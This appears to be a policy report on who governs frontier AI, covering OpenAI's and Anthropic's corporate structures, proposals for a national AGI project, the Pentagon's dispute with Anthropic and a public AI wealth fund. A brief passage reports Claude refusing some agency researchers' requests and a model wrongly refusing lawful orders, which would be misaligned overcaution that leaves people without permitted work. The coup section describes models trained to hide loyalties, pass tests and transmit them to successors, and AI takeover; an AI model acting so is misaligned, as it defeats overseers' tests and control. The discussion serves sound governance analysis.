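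The companies' political support is harder to interpret. Two trade associations, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Business Software Alliance, are among the backers of the CREATE AI Act. Senator Cory Booker, one of the bill's sponsors, says it would keep a few large companies from being the only ones to shape AI research. The industry probably wouldn't support the bill if it saw NAIRR as a threat. But companies also benefit from a larger supply of trained researchers, so their support doesn't prove that NAIRR would strengthen their hold on the market.

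Having many donors reduces the power of each one, and NSF's own supercomputers would keep working if every donor left. But refusing donations would not end the dependence on chip suppliers. New York bought Beta with its own consortium's money, and the chips still came from Nvidia. A public owner does gain the right to decide who uses the machine for as long as it works, without needing a donor to renew its support.

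CalCompute's owned platform would give California that right if the legislature ever paid for it. But SB 53 also lets the University of California accept private donations to build CalCompute, and the section allowing them doesn't limit how much can come from AI companies.

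## OpenAI: a public mission inside a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that relied on donations, as CalCompute might have to. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. By June 2026 it had raised more than $185 billion and was still far from profitable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* (2026). A nonprofit board still appoints the directors of the company that spends this money. OpenAI's history shows how well a developer can keep a promise to the public while it continues to need more capital.

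### Donors, then capped investors

The original OpenAI had no shareholders, and nobody could take a profit from its work. Its board chose its own members. The founders incorporated it in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises charities with assets in that state. These two officials could hold the board to its mission on the public's behalf, but only the voters of Delaware and California elect them.

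In 2018 OpenAI declared in a charter that its primary duty was to humanity. It promised not to enable uses of AI that would unduly concentrate power, and to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It also said it would need substantial resources. The charter gave outsiders no way to enforce these promises, and OpenAI's own board decided what they meant.

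Donations could not pay for the computing and staff that OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, but investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later ones. Any return above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. If an early investment of $10 million grew to $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $500 million. A cap this high would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, which was the outcome its founders were worried about.

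Microsoft became OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its data centres, but neither role gave it a vote on who sat on the board.

### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board exercised its legal right to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the employees then threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

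Within a week, people with no formal vote had overturned the board's decision to dismiss Altman. The directors had the power to dismiss a chief executive, but they couldn't run OpenAI without its researchers or Microsoft's computers. Employees also held stakes that would have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed. The board may have been wrong about Altman, and it explained itself so poorly that many employees may have sincerely thought it was wrecking the company. A board with a better-prepared case might have kept some of them.

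### The recapitalisation

According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, the failed dismissal also set off OpenAI's effort to restructure. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. After they intervened, OpenAI announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

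Investors still wanted ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The Japanese group SoftBank had made $22.5 billion of funding conditional on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of other people the company affects.

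The duty is weak by itself. A Delaware public benefit corporation has to report on its progress only every other year, and only to its shareholders, as HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations* explains. Shareholders can sue if they think the directors have struck the wrong balance, but the public can't.

At closing, the Foundation held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. The Foundation gave up its claim to everything above the caps in exchange for a share of all gains, starting from the first dollar. It also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would take growth of nearly 17% a year. The Foundation probably does better under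 the new terms if OpenAI is moderately successful. But if OpenAI comes to dominate the economy, investors will keep gains that the caps would have sent to the Foundation.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI goes well beyond what the law requires of a public benefit corporation. The Foundation owns Class N shares, which give its board the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell itself, and must publish an annual progress report.

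How the Foundation uses these powers depends on its directors. It had eight after the recapitalisation, and seven of them, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The eighth, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. OpenAI agreed that within a year one more director would serve only on the Foundation's board, which would leave six of the eight overseeing a company they also direct. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance. Directors on both boards must take annual training on whom they owe their duties to, which the company's chief compliance officer helps to provide.

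If the safety committee held back a model while customers were leaving for a rival, the Foundation's board could respond by narrowing the committee's authority. It would have to warn California's attorney general first, but it wouldn't need his consent. He would also get 21 days' notice before the Foundation agreed to change the company's mission, hand over control of the company or give up its own right to appoint directors. In that time he could hire experts at the Foundation's expense and, if necessary, go to court.

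That is a real check if the attorney general is willing to use it. California has its own reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The memorandum's first commitment is to keep both headquarters in the state, and the preamble mentions thousands of jobs.

Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reports that Page Hedley, a former employee who had helped organise letters urging the attorneys general to block the deal, still saw two "silver linings" in it: the safety committee's power to halt releases and the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety. Another critic, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board tried to impose its judgement in 2023, but the result on balance supports his conclusion.

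### New investors and a planned listing

In March 2026 OpenAI raised another $122 billion, which valued it at $852 billion. Investors in that round bought about 14% of the company. If the Foundation bought none of the new shares and nothing else changed, its stake fell from 26% to about 22%, although the stake's value rose to about $190 billion. The Foundation can still appoint every director, because that right comes with the Class N shares and doesn't depend on how much of the company it owns.

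OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June. Shortly before, a court had rejected a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, that could have forced a major change in its leadership. Musk lost because he had sued too late, and his lawyer planned to appeal, according to Eadicicco and Duffy (2026) in *OpenAI files for IPO*. The ruling was about the time limit, so it doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its founding promises.

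In September OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. By December it was trying to raise up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and expected to list in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that it lowered both figures because investors showed less interest than it had expected. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reports that OpenAI had discussed letting the US government take a stake. Stock market investors could not elect OpenAI's directors unless the Foundation gave up its rights, but they could sell their shares if the safety committee delayed a product. That would make OpenAI's next round of funding more expensive.

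### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to give safety a clearer priority. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has never had a nonprofit owner. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect their own successors. The trust owns a single share, which pays nothing, but the share lets the trust elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors.

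Before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the trust could fill four of the seven board seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of these seats became vacant in May and was still empty on 7 October. For more than four months, the trust had only three of the six directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. Nothing suggests that anyone outside the trust caused the delay. But the trust exists to keep a majority on the board, and it should have filled the seat sooner, particularly when the company was about to sell shares to the public.

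The listing gave the founders more power. Through a new share, they hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many shares the public buys. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors by itself, and other shareholders, with the founders holding a majority of the votes, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, who may have the deciding vote, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, to appoint or remove that person.

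Companies listed on Nasdaq normally need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of its board, and it has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust's control of the board therefore allows a founder to help block the trust's nominee.

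The founders can also get rid of the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders approve, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita told NPR that founders and employees could combine against the trustees in a dispute over safety, and Mowshowitz (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus. Employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, so a delay that took 5% off the share price would cost them almost $12 billion. Many of them joined because they cared about safety and might side with the trust anyway, but the 2023 revolt at OpenAI shows how much the outcome of such a dispute depends on employees.

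| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it can appoint | All | Three of seven alone, and a fourth with the nominating committee's consent |
| Financial stake | 26% in October 2025, plus a warrant | None |
| Direct power to halt a release | Yes, through its safety committee | No, only through the directors it elects |
| Who can end its control | Its own board, after notifying California's attorney general | All seven founders together with a majority of voting shareholders |

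The trust is better protected from financial temptation, while the Foundation has more formal power. No public dispute has shown whether the trust would use its power. Its appointees include the co-founder of Netflix and the head of the drug company Novartis, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. He expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

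The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace Anthropic's work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a weaker commitment, under which Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on compute, about six times the cash it holds. If the board held back a major model for a year, the company would lose revenue while much of this bill still came due.

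### Was private capital the only way?

OpenAI argues that the new structure lets it raise capital and keep talented staff while the Foundation still controls the company. The record supports OpenAI on the need for capital. It has raised $185 billion, about 70 times what the NAIRR Task Force requested for American researchers over six years. NPR reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its listing and another $26 billion from a private share sale. No government has offered a civilian AI laboratory anything close to these sums.

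But OpenAI built GPT-4, the leading model of its time, while its investors' profits were still capped. About two-thirds of the $185 billion came in a single round after the caps ended. So investors were willing to fund frontier research on restrictive terms when it cost billions, but became less willing as the cost rose to tens of billions. OpenAI might have kept the caps if it had accepted slower growth, though it would have risked falling behind competitors that had none.

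The companies are also right that their public-benefit structures still impose legal duties. OpenAI's directors would break a written rule if they released a model they thought unsafe in order to please shareholders. A violation would be hard to prove, since the same directors decide how safe the model is. The structures do even less to prevent concentration of power. The Foundation could carry out all its duties and still leave a handful of people in charge of one of the world's most capable AI systems. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, made a similar complaint about Anthropic, telling HeadTopics that its structure "gives no avenue for public accountability through shareholder activism". Shareholder votes would be a poor substitute for democratic control, but the founders' majority prevents even large public pension funds from forcing a change.

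### A public laboratory with the same costs

A public laboratory would avoid some of OpenAI's problems because it would have no shareholders to profit when it relaxed its rules. But it would still depend on scarce researchers and a few chip and cloud suppliers. If its budget fell short, its managers would probably look for private money, as the EU did for the gigafactories. OpenAI's investors could change the terms without a vote by making their next payment conditional on the change, and a finance minister could do the same to a public laboratory.

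OpenAI is only one company, and it never had the guaranteed public funding that CERN has. Its directors also chose their own successors and had no voters backing them when the staff rebelled. OpenAI's history doesn't show whether a board that answered to a legislature would have held out longer or given in to any politicians who wanted Altman back.

The case does offer some evidence for public authority. Without the two attorneys general, the nonprofit would probably have lost control of the company altogether. They used ordinary charity law, and no money of their own, to obtain their conditions from a company about to receive billions. They could do this only because OpenAI had started as a charity. Anthropic, which has always been a company, could give its founders a majority of the votes without asking either attorney general.

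## A single national project: what government control would concentrate

The attorneys general of California and Delaware imposed conditions on OpenAI, but its directors still run it. Some Americans want the federal government to go much further and lead the development of advanced AI. A national project could get far more money than any public laboratory has had, and voters could replace the politicians in charge of it. But those politicians also command the armed forces and the police, so a government with the only frontier AI could become much more powerful than any AI company.

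### A Manhattan Project for AI

The best-known proposal comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. The first of its 32 recommendations in November 2024 was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission described AGI as systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

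The original Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, or perhaps $30–40 billion in today's money. The four largest technology companies planned to invest more than that in an average month of 2026, so a government would struggle to match them from nothing. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the new project would have to use "contract vehicles with AI companies". Contracts would still allow central control. Companies such as DuPont built and ran many of the Manhattan Project's plants, but the army decided what they made and who could know about it.

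Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted something similar in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*, with some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He thought officials would realise that private laboratories could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and would not trust them with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The laboratories might then work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

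### Powers that only governments have

A government can keep a model more secret than a company can, because it can make it a crime to reveal that the model exists. Most members of Congress who voted to fund the Manhattan Project didn't know what it was for, and Harry Truman got a full briefing only after he became president. Legislators who didn't know what a national AI could do would be in no position to set limits on it.

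Military competition also makes it harder to slow down, because a government may fear losing a war if it delays a model, a greater threat than the loss of customers a company may face. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, as saying of AI that "the risk of not being first is high".

Governments can deny AI to other countries too. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Anthropic blocked Claude in June 2026, which Blick attributed to US export controls. At home, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill defence orders before any others. The commission wanted AI equipment to have the Pentagon's highest priority rating. If chips were scarce, a university consortium that had ordered first might still have to wait behind the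 national project.

A single project would put all these powers under one chain of command. The president, through one director, could decide what the project trained and who could use it, and could classify any evidence of abuse.

### One project or several?

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single Western project with several competing ones. Forethought finds it very unclear which would be better, but its best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

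Merging the Western laboratories would remove some of the pressure to neglect safety in order to beat a Western rival. Forethought expects the gain to be modest, since regulation could also reduce this pressure. Competition sometimes helps safety too, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

A single national project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Suppose separate American laboratories would take 24 months to build a certain model and China would take 30. If pooling their chips let the Americans finish in 18 months, their lead would grow from 6 months to 12, and they could use some of that time for safety testing. But if bureaucracy added three months, and China responded by merging its own laboratories and finishing in 24, the lead would shrink to three months. Even if the lead did grow, politicians who had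 promoted the project as a race might find it hard to pause.

It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure. If three laboratories each had a 10% chance of losing their model weights to thieves in a given year, and the risks were independent, there would be a 27% chance that at least one did. A single project would be safer only if its own risk were below 27%. It would have the best government protection, but it would be a more valuable target, and its very large staff would be hard to guard. Forethought thinks merging would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to keep trying. The government could also provide or require strong security at several laboratories without merging them.

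Forethought worries mainly that a single project would concentrate power inside the country. With no rival laboratory, few outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose abuse. The project would not have to sell its best model to compete, so everyone else might have only much weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the president than any one of several laboratories could.

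A well-designed project could reduce these dangers. It might do only the main stage of training and the safety tests, then share models close to the frontier with several companies, which would adapt them and sell access. The law could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Forethought doubts that such rules would hold once the project became very powerful, because the people in charge could change them more easily than they could get rid of a competing laboratory.

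Some supporters say a single project is inevitable because training will become too expensive for more than one. Forethought replies that a second developer can enter once revenue is more than double the cost of training. That is slightly optimistic, because competition also lowers prices. In the Cournot model described earlier, a lone developer earns S/4 before its fixed cost, and each of two developers earns S/9. A second developer can therefore break even only if the first was earning at least 2.25 times the fixed cost. A large enough market would still support several developers.

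Even if several projects survived, the leader could still pull far ahead. To prevent this, Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods). If compute kept growing 4.1-fold a year, these models would be at most about 20 months behind, and less once better methods are counted.

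Much of the disagreement depends on which danger people fear most. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10% and admits it has not modelled the trade-off. Someone who thinks a single careless laboratory could cause such a catastrophe has more reason to want only one project, because each extra developer adds to the chance of a fatal mistake.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

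In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a few people could use advanced AI to take control of a country. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed many others to cooperate. The Soviet hardliners' coup attempt of August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems operated the weapons, watched the population and did most of the work of government, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

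AI could also have hidden loyalties. A developer might train a model to behave normally in every test but serve one person when it mattered. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and even honest engineers might spread it without knowing.

Exclusive access creates another danger. A project's leaders could keep its strongest model for themselves and set thousands of copies to work on strategy, hacking and weapons design. Company executives could do this too, but they would still need to obtain weapons or win over the military. A head of state already has legal authority over soldiers, so a national project would put the AI and the weapons under the same control.

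Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, even when the developer's own leaders ask. Outside experts would check models for hidden loyalties, and developers would keep records of how staff used the most powerful models. Several institutions would have access to strong AI, so that a legislature could examine the executive's plans with comparable tools. Armed forces would buy from more than one developer so that one corrupted model could not control all their systems.

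Until robots can replace soldiers and police officers, a coup will need people to hold cities, and those people can refuse to take part. A fully automated coup is therefore probably a more distant danger, but AI could help coup plotters much sooner by identifying which officers would refuse and suggesting how to remove them.

Another objection is that AI powerful enough to seize a country might keep it for itself. A reader commenting on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that the risks of a human coup and an AI takeover are connected, because plotters would have to trust their AI and could not easily use other people to control it. If that is right, preventing human coups would also remove one opportunity for AI to take over.

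The safeguards have drawbacks too. Giving more institutions access to dangerous capabilities creates more opportunities for theft, although lending a model to a parliamentary committee is much safer than publishing it. Someone also has to decide which orders a model should refuse. A model that wrongly refused a lawful order in wartime could get people killed, which is what the US defence department claimed to fear from Claude.

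### What Washington has done so far

By late 2026, the United States had not combined AGI development into one national project. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, comes closest in rhetoric, because his order compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train models for research. The department soon made agreements with leading AI companies, which remain independent and still build their own frontier models.

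In June 2026 Trump signed an order on the cyber capabilities of frontier models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a legal analysis, explains that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, leads work on a classified test of these capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and they help choose those partners.

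The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Some officials had earlier compared their plans to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump postponed a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

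Ropes & Gray warns that a voluntary scheme may become hard to refuse once most companies have joined. Because the test is secret, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify, and outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats companies equally. The arrangement gives the government and a few companies early access to the most capable models, and the public has no say in who gets it.

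Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Clayton in charge. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, it reports to Trump and his chief of staff and has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and the government's role. It is to consult consumers and religious groups as well as companies. The Force coordinates policy and will not build models, but it brings together the intelligence chief, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency. A body like this could prepare a national project, though nobody has announced that it will.

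### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic let the military use Claude but prohibited two uses, which the appeals court's opinion describes as "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on that opinion for the dispute's early history. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk and his department ordered the company's products removed within 180 days.

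The department could have just bought AI from another company, but it chose the designation, which also let it bar other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a member of the Super Intelligence Force, defended this in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), arguing that a supplier that forbids weapons development is a risk to a department whose other suppliers develop weapons.

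Hegseth had relied on two laws, and courts ruled differently on each. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under the first, which covers sabotage by an "adversary". She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law, two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers risks from "any person", so the government did not have to prove hostile intent.

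The appeals court gave weight to Claude's refusals to help researchers at one agency, and to Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that courts should read unclear parts of the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority also excused the department's failure to follow the law's procedures before imposing the ban. But Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude after delivery.

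On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Meanwhile, the department can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but contractors have to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

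The Pentagon reasonably argues that a company nobody elected should not decide how an elected government fights. But what is lawful is often contested, and the government's own lawyers usually decide first. Under a single national project, the president would set the limits, and there would be no independent supplier that could refuse. Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had other customers, and it could take the government to court. The director of a government laboratory could object or resign, but the president could appoint someone more willing.

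The ruling could also affect a public commons. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government may now be able to use this law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. If a commons banned weapons work in its charter, the Pentagon might use the law to exclude its models. Universities and cloud companies with defence contracts would then have a reason to avoid the commons or press for a weaker charter.

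It also complicates the advice to train models to refuse illegal orders, since the court accepted a model's refusals as evidence of a security risk. If only one supplier added this safeguard, it might lose its contracts. Congress could prevent this by requiring the safeguard in every AI system the military buys.

### China's mixture of companies and state direction

China has not put its developers into one national laboratory either. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and Alibaba is a listed company, and they compete with several start-ups. The state directs them through industrial plans, public investment funds and subsidised computing. Since 2023 it has also required many public AI services to pass a security assessment and follow its content rules. Press reports in 2025 described travel restrictions on some DeepSeek employees. Chinese developers have still published the weights of many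 of their models, which gives users abroad some independence from both the companies and the state. But competition does much less to limit the government within China, because a company that defied it would be unlikely to win in court.

### What would separate a commons from a government monopoly

A national project and a commons could both belong to the public, but they would differ most when a leader tried to misuse them. Suppose a president ordered a public AI operator to cut off a state government that was suing him. If he could dismiss the operator's director at will, he could keep replacing directors until one obeyed.

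A board with independent appointments would slow a president's takeover of the project. If the board had nine members serving nine-year terms, with one seat falling vacant each year, even a president who filled every vacancy would appoint only four members in a four-year term, one short of a majority. Legislators, users and state governments could choose some members to make a takeover harder still. These protections work only if the president can't dismiss members early, but American presidents have claimed the power to remove officials whom Congress meant to protect.

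With several operators, the state government could move its services from one to another. This protection depends least on anyone's good behaviour, provided that the operators have separate budgets, managers and machines, but it is expensive. If two operators evenly split a budget that could pay for ten of today's frontier training runs, and costs grew 2.5-fold a year, each would fall behind about nine months sooner than a single operator would. They could save money by sharing one training run and serving the model separately. That would protect access, but whoever directed the shared run would still decide what the model learned. A project shared with other countries could add operators outside the president's control.

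If the rules were published, the state government could appeal to them. The charter could list the grounds for suspending a user, who decides, and how to challenge the decision. This procedure can be public even though a few details of dangerous capabilities may have to stay secret, as in the NSA's test.

Courts could then enforce the charter, though perhaps too slowly. Anthropic waited almost six months for its final judgment in California, and the appeals court's deference to the government shows how much harder it is to win when national security is involved. The charter could therefore let users keep their access during an appeal unless the operator persuaded a judge of an immediate danger.

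Outside auditors would help expose unannounced orders. For example, the operator might blame the cut-off on a technical fault, and auditors could check that claim against its logs. They would also need the model's weights and training records to look for hidden loyalties. Some of this material would be classified, so they would need security clearances and the right to report to legislators from more than one party. If they reported only to the president, he could suppress their findings.

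## Public shareholding in AI companies: the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund proposal

A government can own part of the companies that develop AI instead of running its own laboratory. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed this for the United States in June 2026. His bill would transfer half of every large AI company to the public through a sovereign wealth fund, in which a government holds investments for its citizens. About seven in ten Americans favoured such a transfer in a survey that month, according to Schena (2026). President Trump has also spoken in favour of federal stakes in AI companies, and OpenAI has reportedly offered a 5% stake in itself.

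### Income and votes

A public fund could receive shares with votes or without them.

If a company with 100 shares issues 100 new ones to a public fund, the fund owns half the company. Someone who had 10 of the original shares still has 10, but their stake falls from 10% to 5%. The fund pays nothing, so the company is worth no more than before. If it was worth $100 billion, each share falls from $1 billion to $500 million, and the earlier owners lose $50 billion between them.

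Suppose the company pays $2 billion a year in dividends.

| Public stake | New shares issued | Public income per year | Public share of votes | What an earlier 10% owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% without votes | 100 | $1 billion | None | 5% of income, 10% of votes |
| 50% with votes | 100 | $1 billion | 50% | 5% of income, 5% of votes |
| 5% without votes | About 5.3 | $100 million | None | 9.5% of income, 10% of votes |

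A founder who held 51 of the original 100 shares would still control the company if the public's shares had no votes, even if the public received half of the income. If the public's shares had votes, the founder's share of the vote would fall to about a quarter.

With exactly half of the votes, the fund could block any decision that needs a majority, but it couldn't pass one if all the other owners voted against it. But many shareholders of listed companies don't vote. If the owners of 20 of the other 100 shares didn't vote, the fund would cast 100 of the 180 votes, or 56%, and win.

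A government can also hold a veto in a company without receiving income from it. In 2025 the Trump administration obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it block some of the company's decisions, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

### The terms of the bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026 as S. 4825. It covers companies that earn more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Training Switzerland's Apertus took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, while training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took almost four times that number.

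AI companies that also run other businesses would have 90 days to separate the two, which is very little time for a company like Alphabet or Microsoft. The AI company could not finance a non-AI business, be owned by one, or share directors with one. Google's AI laboratory would therefore lose the advertising profits that help pay for its data centres.

Each AI company would then issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of every class of its stock. The bill would also tax every later issue of shares, including those that employees receive as pay, so that the public stake never fell below half. Sanders' press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, nonetheless calls this a "one-time 50% tax". A company that handed over too few shares would owe 60%.

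Applying the rule to every class of shares could disrupt the governance of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Treasury would receive as many Class N shares as the OpenAI Foundation owns, so the Foundation would lose its exclusive right to appoint OpenAI's directors. At Anthropic, the Treasury would receive duplicates of the single share through which the company's trust elects directors and of the share that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes. Two shares can't each carry 50.1% of the votes, so Anthropic's rules would have to change.

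A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would vote all the public's shares and choose as many directors as those votes allowed. The president would appoint the commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation, choosing four from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from lists supplied by the speaker of the House. Some seats would require experience in a field such as labour, public investment funds, AI or privacy. Commissioners would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

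The companies would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Their directors could pursue these goals even at the company's expense, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The commission would publish its votes every quarter. Commissioners could not own shares in the companies or work for one within five years of leaving the commission.

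The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee, and PolicySoup's *S. 4825 (119th) Legislative Design* still lists it there. According to Roll Call (2026), it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterms, but the bill will lapse when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. It would then need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

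### How much the public would receive

Sanders' office values the fund at $7 trillion and says a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. But the bill only authorises Congress to appropriate that money each year, for direct payments or for services such as health care, education and housing.

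The larger problem is that the fund would hold shares rather than cash, and the bill rules out payments that would require selling them. For the fund to receive $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, since half would go to other shareholders. Many of these companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, have recently been spending more than they earn. If the companies paid dividends worth 0.5% of their value, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 a person. The commission could push for higher dividends, but the companies would then have less to spend on chips and research.

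Sanders' office also says that if share prices fell, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. Taxpayers would lose no purchase money, because they would have paid nothing for the shares. But if Congress had come to rely on the fund to pay for housing or health care, a crash would leave those programs short of money.

### Federal stakes and OpenAI's offer

The Trump administration already owns shares in many companies, but it bought them rather than collecting them as a tax. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted 41 such companies by late 2026, according to CBS News. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that Congress did not approve this programme and that analysts say parts of its legal basis are untested.

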